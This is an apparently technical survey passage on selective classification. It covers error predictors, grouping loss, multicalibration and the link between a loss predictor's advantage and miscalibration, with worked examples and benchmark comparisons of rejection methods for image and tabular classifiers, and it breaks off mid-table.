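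An error predictor had more to gain on ImageNet-R, but the tree learned from labelled ImageNet-R images. An operator who fits an error predictor before the inputs change has no such labels, and regions fitted to ordinary photographs may not separate good answers from bad ones on images of tattoos. The grouping loss on unusual inputs therefore measures what an error predictor could gain with labelled examples of those inputs, and most operators can't count on gaining that much.

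Recalibration can't reduce grouping loss, because inputs that had the same score before still have the same score afterward. It can increase the loss by merging different scores. In the four-group example, the model's overall accuracy is 0.7875. Using that as the score for every input gives perfect calibration but a grouping loss of 0.027, more than twice that of the model's own confidence. A score can therefore be better calibrated on average and still be useless for ranking. This is one reason for multicalibration, a stricter requirement that confidence match accuracy within many subgroups.

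### When the classifier is too simple

One source of grouping loss is a base model that can't represent the true posterior. A simple model may put the boundary between two labels in the best possible place and still be most confident where it makes its errors. *Boosting with Abstention* (2016) illustrates this with a figure of inputs along a line, with a stretch of positive examples, a stretch of negative ones and a mixed stretch at the far end. The best classifier of the permitted type is a single cut between the positives and the negatives. The mixed region should be rejected, but the classifier is confident there because its score grows with distance from the cut.

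For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Every label is positive between 0 and 5 and negative between 5 and 8, while each label between 8 and 10 is equally likely to be positive or negative. The best single cut is at 5. It misclassifies half of the inputs between 8 and 10 and no others, so its overall error rate is 10%. Suppose also that the model's confidence rises with distance from the cut.

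Suppose each rejection incurs a loss of 0.25. Accepting everything gives an average loss of 0.10 per input, while rejecting exactly the inputs above 8 gives 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. No threshold on the model's confidence achieves this. The model is least confident around 5, where it is always right, so rejecting those inputs only adds to the loss. Rejecting the least confident 20%, which lie between 4 and 6, raises the selective risk from 10% to 12.5%, whereas rejecting the inputs above 8 reduces it to zero. The AUROC of the model's confidence is about 0.17, far worse than chance.

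No recalibration would solve the problem. Inputs between 0 and 2 are as far from the cut as inputs between 8 and 10, so they have the same confidence, but the model is always right on the first group and right only half the time on the second. Even a rule that can reject high-confidence predictions has an average loss of at least 0.10. The error predictor that solves the problem is no more complicated than the classifier. It is also a single cut, placed at 8, and it adds the second boundary that the classifier lacks.

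Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, proposed choosing the classifier and the rejection function from two different sets of functions. Thresholding the classifier's own score is a special case of this approach. They reported that their algorithms could improve notably on the best existing confidence-based method. But they trained the classifier and the rejection function together, so the improvement doesn't show how much a separate rejection function would add to a frozen classifier.

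It is less clear how often large networks fail in this way, since they can represent much more than a single cut. Rabanser and Papernot compared a small convolutional network with two larger networks on CIFAR-100 and on a set of car photographs. They also compared logistic regression with a small neural network on artificial data. In each case, the model with less capacity was further from the perfect-ordering oracle. This fits the argument, but distance from the oracle also depends on errors that no rejection score could have predicted, so the comparison doesn't isolate bad ranking. Rabanser and Papernot note that a base model closer to the true posterior also tends to have a more useful confidence, which would leave less room for an error predictor to improve on it.

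### Estimation errors and separate thresholds

A model that could represent the true posterior still has to estimate it from a limited and perhaps unrepresentative set of examples. If the resulting two-label model is overconfident to the same degree for both labels, its confidence still ranks inputs correctly, and adjusting the single rejection threshold gives the optimal rejection region. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore overstate the problem for errors like this when they conclude that Chow's rule is "not appropriate" for confidence scores estimated from data.

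A single threshold on the model's posterior falls short when the error in the estimated probabilities differs between classes. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto proposed a separate threshold for each class to handle this case in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. In their example, two classes have overlapping bell curves. Where the curves overlap, the estimated probabilities are too high for one class and too low for the other, so raising a single threshold corrects one side of the overlap and makes the other worse.

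A model for scans can have this flaw if its training set contained too many malignant cases. Suppose it therefore doubles the odds of malignancy on every scan, and the operator wants to accept answers that are at least 80% likely to be right, which is odds of 4 to 1. When the true odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "malignant", the model's odds are 8 to 1, a confidence of 0.889. When the true odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "benign", the model's odds are 2 to 1, a confidence of 0.667. The right thresholds are therefore 0.889 for "malignant" and 0.667 for "benign". A single threshold of 0.80 would accept "malignant" answers with a true probability as low as 0.667 and reject "benign" answers with a true probability as high as 0.889.

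Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class can recover some of the grouping loss using only the model's own output. If the four-group model always answered "benign" in group B and "malignant" in group C, thresholds of 0.75 for "benign" and 0.85 for "malignant" would accept B and reject C. At a rejection cost of 0.25, this would achieve the minimum average cost of 0.150 without using any more information from the scan. If both groups contained both answers in equal proportion, separate thresholds would gain nothing.

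Fumera and colleagues state that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds gives at least as high an accuracy as a single threshold. Matching the single threshold is always possible, since the class thresholds can all be the same. To find better ones, they start with thresholds so low that nothing is rejected, then repeatedly make the increase that gains the most accuracy per additional rejection. They stop at the highest rejection rate allowed. This search may not find the best combination.

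They tried it on optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, using 15 measurements per pixel to identify one of five types of land cover, such as potatoes or bare soil. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network on 5,124 pixels and tested them on another 5,820. At rejection rates up to 20%, a separate threshold for each class gave higher accuracy than a single threshold for both classifiers. However, the researchers chose all the thresholds using the test pixels. Five thresholds will nearly always fit a given set of pixels better than one, so the experiment doesn't show that the advantage would hold on new pixels.

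Choosing the thresholds on separate data becomes difficult when there are many classes. The ImageNet validation set has 50 pictures per class, so a classifier that is 80% accurate makes about ten errors per class, which is very little data for setting a threshold. Recalibration methods that adjust each class separately seem to have a similar problem. Rabanser and Papernot advise against two of them, vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling, citing experiments in which both consistently lowered the AUROC of classifiers with many classes.

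## When does beating the model's posterior reveal a flaw in the model?

Separate thresholds for each class, a second cut, and a decision tree on a network's features can each outperform a model's own confidence by finding inputs where the model's probabilities are wrong. Gollakota and colleagues prove that this holds in general for problems with two labels. If any predictor of the model's loss beats the estimate implied by the model's own posterior, the difference between the two estimates identifies inputs where the posterior is systematically off. Conversely, finding such inputs makes it possible to build a better loss predictor, so the two tasks are about equally hard.

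### The loss implied by the model's own posterior

The label y is 1 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign", and p is the model's probability of "malignant". A loss function ℓ(y, p) measures how bad p was given the label, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem is about *proper* losses, for which stating the true probability always gives the lowest expected loss. Squared loss, (y − p)², is proper, but absolute loss, |y − p|, is not. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected absolute loss is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1 rather than at p = 0.7.

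If labels really occurred with probability p, the model's expected loss would be

H(p) = p × ℓ(1, p) + (1 − p) × ℓ(0, p).

Gollakota and colleagues call the forecast H(p) the *self-entropy predictor*, because for cross-entropy, the usual training loss, H(p) is the entropy of the model's posterior. For squared loss it is p(1 − p). It needs no training, only the model's output. The *advantage* of another loss predictor f is the amount by which it lowers the squared error of the forecast:

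advantage = average of (ℓ − H(p))² − average of (ℓ − f)².

An error predictor is a loss predictor for a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. H(p) is then one minus the model's own confidence.

With two labels, the loss at a given p can take only two values, so it lies on a straight line in y:

ℓ(y, p) = H(p) + (y − p) × H′(p), where H′(p) = ℓ(1, p) − ℓ(0, p).

For a proper loss, H′ is also the slope of H wherever H is differentiable. The self-entropy predictor's error is therefore the model's residual, (y − p), times a factor that depends only on p, and the theorem relies on this.

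Suppose the four-group model has two labels and always answers "malignant", so p is its confidence. At p = 0.80, the squared loss is 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

| Group | p | True probability of "malignant" | Self-entropy forecast | True expected loss | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.0081 |
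| C | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0081 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.1519 | 0.1519 | 0.00405 |

The forecast of 0.16 is exactly the average of 0.07 and 0.25, because calibration makes the self-entropy forecast right on average among inputs with the same p. But the forecast is wrong for both groups. A loss predictor that could tell B from C would forecast 0.07 and 0.25, for an advantage of 0.00405. That is about a tenth of the self-entropy predictor's squared error, and the rest of that error is due to chance.

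### Multicalibration

The flaw in this model is a failure of *multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a standard of fairness between groups of people. Such a failure can be hard to notice. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a predictor that is miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall calibration error much.

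Multicalibration combines ordinary calibration with *multiaccuracy*. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) defines multiaccuracy as requiring predictions to be unbiased under each of a stated set of input reweightings, for example within every age group. A model can be unbiased within a group and still miscalibrated there, which multicalibration also rules out. Suppose that among patients under 40, answers with confidence 0.9 are right 80% of the time, and an equal number with confidence 0.6 are right 70% of the time. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 75%, so the model is unbiased for these patients, but neither confidence level matches its accuracy.

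Gollakota and colleagues measure the failure with a set W of weight functions. Each function w in W gives every input a weight between −1 and 1, and may use both the model's prediction and other facts about the input. Then

multicalibration error = the largest |average of (y − p) × w| over all w in W.

If w is 1 in group B and 0 elsewhere, the average is the model's bias in that group times the group's share of inputs, or 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375. If w is 1 in B and −1 in C, both groups contribute and the average is 0.075. A weight function that gives a large average is called a *witness*, because it shows where the model goes wrong.

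### The theorem and its proof

Take any set F of loss predictors with values between 0 and 1, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. The theorem builds the weight functions from these predictors. W contains, for each f in F, the weight

w = (f − H(p)) × H′(p).

It also needs a slightly larger set of predictors, F′, which contains every mixture (1 − β)H(p) + βf with β between −1 and 1, cut off at 0 and 1. A negative β moves the forecast away from f, which helps if f tends to be high where the loss is low. The theorem of Gollakota and colleagues is then

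½ × (largest advantage in F) ≤ multicalibration error over W ≤ √(largest advantage in F′).

For the left-hand inequality, let δ = f − H(p) be the change that f makes to the self-entropy forecast. Expanding the squares gives

advantage = 2 × average of δ(ℓ − H(p)) − average of δ².

The last term is never positive, so the average of δ(ℓ − H(p)) must be at least half the advantage. Since ℓ − H(p) equals (y − p)H′(p), that average is also the average of (y − p) × δH′(p), and δH′(p) is one of the weights in W. A change to the forecast can only help if it correlates with the forecast's error, which here is the model's own residual multiplied by H′(p).

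The proof of the right-hand inequality reverses the argument. Suppose the average of (y − p) × δH′(p) is a > 0 (if it is negative, we can reverse the sign of δ). If we forecast H(p) + aδ instead of H(p), the same expansion gives an advantage of 2a² minus a² times the average of δ², which is at least a² because |δ| ≤ 1. Clipping the forecast to [0, 1] can't make it worse, because the loss is always in that range.

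In the four-group example, let F contain only the predictor that knows the true expected losses. It lowers the forecast by 0.09 in B and raises it by 0.09 in C. The slope H′(0.80) is 1 − 2 × 0.80 = −0.6, so the weights are 0.054 in B and −0.054 in C. The residuals average 0.15 in B and −0.15 in C, and the multicalibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.054 = 0.00405. The theorem's three quantities are therefore

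0.0020 ≤ 0.0041 ≤ 0.0636.

The right-hand side is a loose bound. For a violation of 0.00405, the theorem guarantees an advantage of only 0.00405², or about 0.000016, although the actual advantage is 250 times as large. The guarantee is better for a coarser witness that records only the direction of the model's error in each group. If δ is −1 in B and 1 in C, the average is 0.045, which guarantees an advantage of 0.045², or about 0.0020. The proof's recipe then gives forecasts of 0.115 for B and 0.205 for C, and their actual advantage is 0.0030, three quarters of the maximum.

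The left-hand side is more useful in practice. If a model's multicalibration error is at most 0.01, no loss predictor in F can have an advantage above 0.02. If an operator finds a predictor with a real advantage, they can also find where the model's probabilities are too high or too low, since f − H(p) is easy to compute.

To show that the advantage is real, it has to be measured on data that neither model was fitted to. For an error predictor that knows the true probabilities in the four-group example, the advantage is 0.01125. With 200 labelled test inputs, the standard error of that advantage is about 0.0056, so even this ideal predictor's advantage would be barely distinguishable from chance.

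A model with such a flaw may still perform well by a looser standard. An *omnipredictor* is a model that does about as well as every model in a benchmark set, for every loss in some family. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that a model can meet this standard without being calibrated, multiaccurate or multicalibrated. One reason is that moving an omnipredictor's outputs towards the true posterior can only lower its loss, so many models qualify, including some whose errors are easy to predict. However, multicalibration over a rich set of groups does guarantee that a model is an omnipredictor. An error predictor with an advantage therefore shows that a model could be better, but the model may already be as good as the available alternatives.

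### Predictions that hide the flaw

The factor H′(p) can be zero, and the theorem then gives no information about the model's calibration. This happens where both labels give the same loss. A model that outputs 0.5 for every scan has a squared loss of exactly 0.25 whether the scan is benign or malignant. The self-entropy predictor also forecasts 0.25, so no error predictor can beat it. Yet the model would be badly miscalibrated if 90% of the scans were malignant.

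Where H′(p) is close to zero, a flaw in the model's probabilities gives the loss predictor only a small advantage. The best possible advantage is the average of (true probability − p)² × H′(p)². For squared loss, H′(p)² is 0.81 at p = 0.95, 0.36 at 0.80, and 0.04 at 0.60. An error of 0.15 in the model's probability therefore adds about 20 times as much to the advantage at 0.95 as at 0.60. A loss predictor trained on squared loss is good at finding overconfident answers but poor at finding flaws in low-confidence ones.

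Gollakota and colleagues suggest auditing with several losses whose H′ is zero at different points. Squared loss and cross-entropy are not enough together, because H′ is zero at 0.5 for both. At least one of the losses has to treat the two labels differently.

An error predictor avoids this problem because its loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the two labels always give different losses and H′ is always 1 or −1. If the model above answers "malignant" every time, its confidence implies an error rate of 50% while the true rate is 10%, and an error predictor would find this easily. Because H′² is always 1, the best possible advantage is the average of (q − s)², where q is the true probability that the answer is right and s is the model's confidence. This average is the sum of the miscalibration and the grouping loss, and it equals 0.01125 in the four-group example. The advantage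 for squared loss was 0.36 times that, because H′(0.80)² is 0.36.

### What the predictor can read

A loss predictor and the weights built from it can use only the information the predictor has access to. The theorem therefore applies separately at each level of access.

| What the loss predictor reads | What an advantage reveals |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction only | The model is miscalibrated |
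| The prediction and the input | The model isn't multicalibrated over functions of the input |
| Internal representations as well | The model isn't multicalibrated over functions of its own features |
| External representations as well | The model isn't multicalibrated over functions of outside information |

The base model computes its internal representations from the input, so a sufficiently powerful error predictor could compute them too. But a small predictor can't reproduce a large network's features, so reading them directly can help it. External representations can contain information that the input lacks. For example, no amount of computation on a scan will produce the patient's history.

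Gollakota and colleagues also count features from another model as external, and mention work that used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to audit a different model's errors. These features add less than a patient's history does, because CLIP computes them from the same picture. If they give a predictor an advantage, the base model could in principle have extracted the same information from the picture alone. CLIP's features are still valuable because CLIP was trained on many other pictures, which may let a predictor learn the pattern in the errors from a few hundred labelled mistakes.

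The third level is relevant to networks that feed one set of features to two heads, one that predicts the label and another that predicts the loss. Gollakota and colleagues point out that, for classification, if after training the loss head has a substantial advantage over the self-entropy predictor, which needs no extra training, then the prediction head is making poor use of features it already has. A developer should therefore want the loss head to have little advantage.

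A separate error predictor can find flaws in a prediction head even after the head has been fully trained. Suppose the head turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and training has minimised cross-entropy. Then the average of (y − p) times each feature is zero on the training data, so no weighted sum of the features can detect a remaining flaw there. But the theorem's weights have the form (f − H(p))H′(p), which isn't a weighted sum of the features even when f is, so some flaws can remain. Others appear only on new data, where a network that fits its training examples almost perfectly makes different mistakes.

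A loss head may also be useful during training. Gollakota and colleagues compare it to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The discriminator helps the generator improve, but by the end of training the generator should ideally be able to fool it. Similarly, a loss head could expose regions where the prediction head is failing, and have no advantage left by the end of training.

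The dilemma also doesn't cover models that have no estimate of their own loss. The Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in pictures, has a module that predicts how well each outline will overlap with the true one. The model doesn't output a probability for every possible true outline, so there may be no self-entropy predictor to compare the module with.

### Experiments on tabular data

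Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two public datasets, Credit Default and Bank Marketing. Credit Default has 30,000 records, according to *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), and the task is to predict who will default on credit-card debt. They trained six kinds of base model: naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression, and a neural network with three hidden layers. For each base model, they fitted four loss predictors: a decision tree, boosted trees (XGBoost), support vector regression, and another three-layer network. All four were trained to predict the base model's squared loss from the input and the base model's prediction.

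To measure multicalibration, the researchers defined 13 subgroups in the credit data and 15 in the bank data from combinations of features such as occupation, education and gender. They calculated a smoothed version of expected calibration error within each subgroup and took the largest value. Loss predictors had a larger advantage when this value was larger, across base models and kinds of loss predictor.

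They then looked within subgroups, using only the neural network as the loss predictor. The decision tree, support vector machine and naive Bayes models were poorly calibrated overall, and for them the loss predictor's advantage was larger in subgroups with higher calibration error. The logistic regression, random forest and neural network models were well calibrated overall, and for them the advantage was negligible in every subgroup.

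The positive results don't show how much the loss predictors gained from reading the input. Each predictor also received the model's confidence, and when a model is badly calibrated overall, a curve fitted to its confidence alone can improve its calibration. Comparing the predictors with recalibrated confidence would have separated the benefit of recalibration from that of reading the input.

The experiments are also a looser test of the theorem than they appear. The theorem's weights come from the loss predictors, but the researchers measured calibration in subgroups chosen beforehand. The choice of subgroups is partly arbitrary. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, for example, uses 15 for the same credit data. A loss predictor could detect a flaw in a region that matches none of them, and the largest of the 15 estimated errors may come from a small subgroup with a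 noisy estimate.

The negligible advantage over well-calibrated models is the more informative result for anyone deciding whether to build an error predictor. The predictor was fairly flexible and had the same information as the base model, but it found almost no pattern in the model's losses. However, both datasets are tables with modest numbers of columns, and a logistic regression or a random forest may extract most of their information, while images leave more for a model to miss.

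### Folding the predictor back into the model

If an error predictor shows where the model's probabilities are wrong, an operator can correct the probabilities. With two labels this takes no further training. Let ê be the predicted probability that the model's answer is wrong. The corrected probability of "malignant" is

1 − ê if the model answered "malignant", and ê if it answered "benign".

In the four-group example, this changes the model's probability from 0.80 to 0.95 in group B and to 0.65 in group C. The squared error of its probabilities falls from 0.1519 to 0.1406, the lowest achievable from the input. The corrected model's confidence ranks inputs as well as the error predictor did, so the operator can threshold that confidence directly and gains nothing from the error predictor.

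Correction can also improve the answers. With two labels, if ê is above 0.5, the other label is more likely to be right, so the corrected model gives that one. In the earlier example, the patient's history splits group D into halves with error probabilities of 0.02 and 0.78. Someone using the history only for rejection would reject the second half, at a loss of 0.25 per rejected input. Reversing those answers instead would give an expected loss of 0.22 and reduce the average loss over all inputs from 0.121 to 0.118. If every answer were accepted, the reversal would raise accuracy in group D from 60% to 88%.

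Suppose the predictor forecasts squared loss instead of the chance of an error. The straight-line formula for the loss still gives a corrected probability:

p + (f − H(p)) / H′(p).

In group B this gives 0.80 + (0.07 − 0.16)/(−0.6) = 0.95, the correct value. Dividing by H′ magnifies errors in the forecast loss when H′ is close to zero. At p = 0.52, H′ is −0.04, so an error of 0.01 in the forecast loss changes the probability by 0.25.

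A safer method uses the predictor only as a witness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that adding a small multiple of a witness to the model's predictions always lowers their squared error. With weights of 1 in B and −1 in C, the violation is 0.075. Adding 0.075 times the weights gives probabilities of 0.875 in B and 0.725 in C. This step removes three quarters of the grouping loss, and an operator can repeat it with a new witness.

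With three or more labels, an error predictor isn't enough to correct the posterior. Suppose a model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "lynx" and 0.2 for "fox", and a good error predictor gives a 0.9 chance that "cat" is wrong. The probability of "cat" should then be 0.1, but the error predictor's output doesn't determine how to divide the other 0.9. Keeping the model's ratio of 3 to 2 would give "lynx" 0.54 and "fox" 0.36, but this is a guess, since the animal in photographs like this one might nearly always be a fox. The error predictor has still revealed a flaw, because the model's confidence in "cat" was far too high. To correct the other probabilities, the operator needs a model trained on the labels themselves, not only on whether the original model's answers were right.

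Correcting the base model can help users who care about different losses, because the self-entropy forecast can be computed for any loss from the same posterior. A separate loss predictor serves only the loss it was trained on. Gollakota and colleagues prove that one training procedure can produce a model for which no predictor in F has an advantage of more than 16α + 4ε over the self-entropy forecast, for any proper loss that doesn't change too sharply with p. The term ε controls how finely the procedure approximates this infinite family of losses, and α is the weakest correlation that the learning algorithm can reliably detect. An α of 0.01 allows an advantage of 0.16, which is large for a squared error, so the result is mainly evidence that such a model is possible in principle.

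### Reasons to keep the predictor separate

Many operators can't retrain the base model because a supplier owns it or because training is too expensive. With two labels, they can still correct it by computing the corrected probability outside the model and treating the model and the correction as one improved classifier. With many labels, they may have too few examples to learn a better posterior but enough to learn where the model fails, since predicting whether an answer is right is much simpler than choosing among a thousand classes. An error predictor is then a reasonable substitute for correcting the posterior.

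Extra information is a stronger reason for a separate predictor. The hospital that bought its X-ray model also has doctors' notes, which the supplier never saw. A model can be multicalibrated over very complicated functions of the X-ray and still be miscalibrated for a simple function of the notes, such as whether the patient has had surgery. If an error predictor beats the model's posterior by using the notes, that isn't evidence that the supplier made poor use of the X-rays. The hospital's best classifier would still combine both sources, but the hospital may prefer to leave an approved model's answers alone and use the notes only to decide which ones a doctor should check.

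The hospital's patients may also differ from those the supplier used. The theorem compares averages over one source of inputs, so an advantage measured at the hospital shows that the model is wrong for the hospital's patients, even if it is perfectly multicalibrated on the supplier's data. A small local predictor can handle this without the supplier maintaining a version of the model for every hospital, though the predictor will need refitting when the mix of patients changes.

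A separate predictor can also guide the collection of new training data. Gollakota and colleagues describe users who find regions of high loss, label more examples there and fine-tune the model on them. Comparing the loss predictor's forecast with the self-entropy forecast can help users choose these regions. Where both forecasts are high, the model already assigns its answer a high chance of error, and the labels may simply be noisy. Where the loss predictor's forecast is much higher, the model is overconfident, and more examples are more likely to help.

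### An advantage is not a better ranking

The theorem is about squared error, but most operators use an error predictor to rank answers. A predictor can have a large advantage in squared error without ranking answers any better. For example, if the four-group model's confidence is squared, recalibrating the squared score gives an advantage of 0.028, more than twice the 0.01125 available in the original model, but leaves the answers in the same order.

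Rabanser and Papernot nevertheless describe a large advantage as a certificate of poor ranking, which conflicts with their own point about recalibration.

They also claim a bound in the other direction. At every coverage, they say, the ranking error is at most √(2 × advantage), where the advantage is the largest that any error predictor in the set can achieve. The bound can fail at low coverage. Suppose 1% of answers have confidence 0.81 and are always wrong, while the other 99% have confidence 0.80 and are right 80% of the time. No error predictor can have an advantage above 0.01 × 0.81² ≈ 0.0066, so the bound is about 0.11. But if an operator accepts only the most confident 1%, every accepted answer is wrong. A better ranking would have given 80% accuracy, so the ranking error is 0.80.

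The proof loses a division by the coverage. If the set of error predictors includes the true error probability, a bound that does hold is

ranking error at coverage k ≤ √(2 × advantage / k).

This is because the loss of accuracy depends only on the answers that either the model's confidence or the best ranking accepts but the other rejects, which are at most a share 2k of all inputs. The model's confidence is at least as high on the answers it wrongly accepts as on those it wrongly rejects, so any loss of accuracy must come from errors in that confidence, and the average squared error limits their total size. At 50% coverage in the four-group example, the bound is 0.21 and the actual ranking error is 0.075. At 1% coverage in the last example, the bound is above 1, so it rules out nothing. An operator who accepts only a small share of answers can therefore lose a lot of accuracy from a flaw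 too small to show up in the average squared error.

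## How much do error predictors gain in image classification?

In 2019, Corbière and colleagues introduced ConfidNet in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*. ConfidNet is a second network that reads a trained classifier's internal features and outputs a new confidence score, which they claimed predicted errors better than the classifier's own confidence. According to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024), Corbière's team worried that the classifier's own confidence may be high for both mistakes and right answers. Rabanser and Papernot still recommend networks of this kind for improving the ranking of answers, although none of their own comparisons includes ConfidNet.

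When an error predictor outperforms a classifier's own confidence, that confidence may be such a poor baseline that a small adjustment to the classifier's outputs would have done as well. The predictor may also have used labelled images that could have trained the classifier instead. Even a real gain may be smaller than the gain from an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points.

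The choice of dataset also limits how large a gain a study can find. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, criticize earlier work for relying on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, where existing methods already had an error rate of about 0.3% at 70% coverage. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so 70% coverage means 7,000 accepted answers, of which about 21 are wrong. A score that removed a third of these errors would remove only seven.

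### Large comparisons

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger et al., 2023) is a large study of failure detection. Rabanser and Papernot use a model's own confidence as a baseline, citing the study's finding that it is often hard to beat.

Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular data. They trained on 60% of each dataset, used two separate 10% portions to set thresholds and tune the methods, and tested on the remaining 20%. Within each dataset, all the methods used the same network architecture. To average across datasets of different difficulty, they divided each method's selective risk by the error rate of always giving the most common label on the same accepted inputs. They call the result the relative error.

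Two of the 18 methods are the error predictors that Franc and colleagues proposed: REG, which learns from squared error, and SELE, which learns from pairs of inputs. On datasets with three or more labels, which 16 of the methods can handle, REG and SELE had the highest average relative errors.

| Method | Relative error at 99% coverage | Relative error at 70% coverage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
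| Ensemble, average confidence | 0.182 | 0.117 | 36% |
| Own confidence | 0.197 | 0.127 | 36% |
| SELE | 0.252 | 0.217 | 14% |
| REG | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0% |

At 99% coverage a method rejects almost nothing, so the first column mostly measures the classifiers' accuracy. REG's classifier made about 30% more errors than the ordinary one because REG and SELE train the classifier on only half of the training data and keep the other half for the error predictor. For REG to be worthwhile, its ranking would have had to make up for those extra errors.

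Rejecting the 30% of predictions in which the ordinary classifier was least confident lowered its relative error by about a third. Rejecting the 30% that REG scored as riskiest didn't lower average relative error at all, and left it twice as high as when the classifier's own confidence was used. REG was also one of the two worst methods on datasets with two labels. Its relative error there fell only from 0.544 to 0.529, while the relative error with the classifier's own confidence fell from 0.488 to 0.363.

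The most likely explanation is that the predictor has too few errors to learn from. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, only a tenth of the held-out answers are marked wrong, and the predictor has to learn from those much of what the classifier's own confidence already contains. An error predictor that started from that confidence and learned only a correction would have less to learn, and could fall back on the confidence when the data showed no pattern.

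In another test, Pugnana and colleagues capped the error rate and let each method accept as many answers as it could, provided the cap held with 99.9% probability. When the cap was a tenth of the error rate of always giving the most common label, the best method accepted 56% of inputs on average, and REG accepted about 40 percentage points fewer. The best method used the model's own confidence, with a threshold chosen by cross-validation, which reuses the training data instead of setting some aside.

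ConfidNet, also among the 18 methods, was in neither the best two nor the worst two by average relative error, so the benchmark does not show that it generally outperforms the model's own confidence. Its coverage was also less reliable on datasets with three or more labels. ConfidNet sometimes missed its target coverage on new data by more than five percentage points, whereas coverage with the model's own confidence never fell more than two points below the target.

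The benchmark doesn't establish a strict order among the methods, because between 8 and 14 of them were statistically indistinguishable from the best, depending on the coverage and the number of labels. The uncertainty estimates also come from resampling the test data, so they leave out variation between training runs. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who would have to give the error predictor examples that the classifier could otherwise use.

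### Networks with a selection head

Some networks learn to classify and to reject at the same time. SelectiveNet, for example, has a prediction head that gives the label and a selection head that gives each picture a score g between 0 and 1. During training, the score weights the loss ℓ:

selective loss = sum of (g × ℓ) / sum of g.

Suppose one picture has a loss of 0.1 and another has a loss of 2.0. Their plain average is 1.05, but if the selection head gives them scores of 1 and 0.2, the selective loss is (0.1 + 0.4) / 1.2 ≈ 0.42. The network can therefore lower its loss by giving difficult pictures low scores. A penalty for average scores below the target coverage prevents the network from rejecting nearly everything. A third head learns from all the pictures equally, so the shared features don't come only from the easy ones.

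Two related methods, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training, add an extra "reject" label and use its probability as the rejection score. All three methods had outperformed ordinary classifiers at rejection, which seemed to show that a separately learned score was better than the classifier's own confidence.

Feng and colleagues tested that explanation by training these networks as usual and ignoring the learned rejection scores. They discarded SelectiveNet's selection head, and for the other two they dropped the extra label and recomputed the softmax over the real labels. They ranked answers by the highest remaining probability. They report that this ranking did better than the learned scores at every coverage and on every dataset they tried.

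For SelectiveNet, both scores rank the same network's answers on the same pictures, so a better classifier can't explain the difference between them. The three methods did produce slightly more accurate classifiers, which can explain why they originally looked good. On ImageNet100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, the ordinary classifier was 85.7% accurate with every answer accepted, compared with 86.2% for SelectiveNet, 86.4% for Self-Adaptive Training and 86.5% for Deep Gamblers. Feng and colleagues conclude that the methods' additions acted as regularisation, meaning they helped the classifier generalise to new pictures.

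However, these selection heads are a weak example of an error predictor. They learn from the classifier's own training pictures, on which a large network may make few mistakes. SelectiveNet also trains for one target coverage at a time, which does little to teach its head how to rank pictures that score well above the threshold. The experiment shows that learning to reject during training is no substitute for the classifier's own confidence, but it provides little evidence about a predictor fitted afterwards to held-out answers.

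Feng and colleagues recommended Self-Adaptive Training with an added term that favours confident predictions, again using the model's own confidence as the score. In Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark, the ensemble and the model's own confidence without this special training had lower average relative errors than this combination on both kinds of dataset. The advantage of the special training therefore seems to depend on the datasets or on how carefully one tunes each method.

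### A better baseline from the same outputs

A classifier's own confidence is one of many scores that an operator can compute from its raw outputs. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) studied ImageNet classifiers whose confidence seemed unusually bad, for models of their accuracy, at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. A simple change to the trained networks' raw outputs removed this apparent failure.

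An error predictor tested against one of those classifiers could have shown a large gain without improving on the simple change. The gain would have come from information that was already in the raw scores but that the softmax step had obscured. A fair baseline therefore includes such an adjustment, tuned on the same held-out pictures as the error predictor. These adjustments have very few settings to fit, so they can work with far fewer labelled errors than an error predictor.

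Reordering the answers doesn't always improve their order. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser's doctoral thesis (2025), lists binning and vector scaling among the ways to reorder answers, but he and Papernot advise against both in their article.

### Ensembles

An ensemble can separate inputs that each of its members gives the same confidence. Suppose that in the four-group example, with two labels, five networks each have a confidence of 0.80 on every input in groups B and C. In group B all five give the same answer, so their average confidence stays at 0.80. In group C three answer "malignant" and two answer "benign", so the average probability of "malignant" is (3 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.20) / 5 = 0.56. The ensemble would then accept B before C. It would still miss errors that all five networks make together.

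Rabanser and Papernot compared the model's own confidence, temperature scaling, Self-Adaptive Training and ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-100. They used a small convolutional network and two larger ones, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50, and averaged the results over five training runs. The figures below are from Rabanser's thesis, with the expected calibration error in brackets after each excess AURC.

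| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
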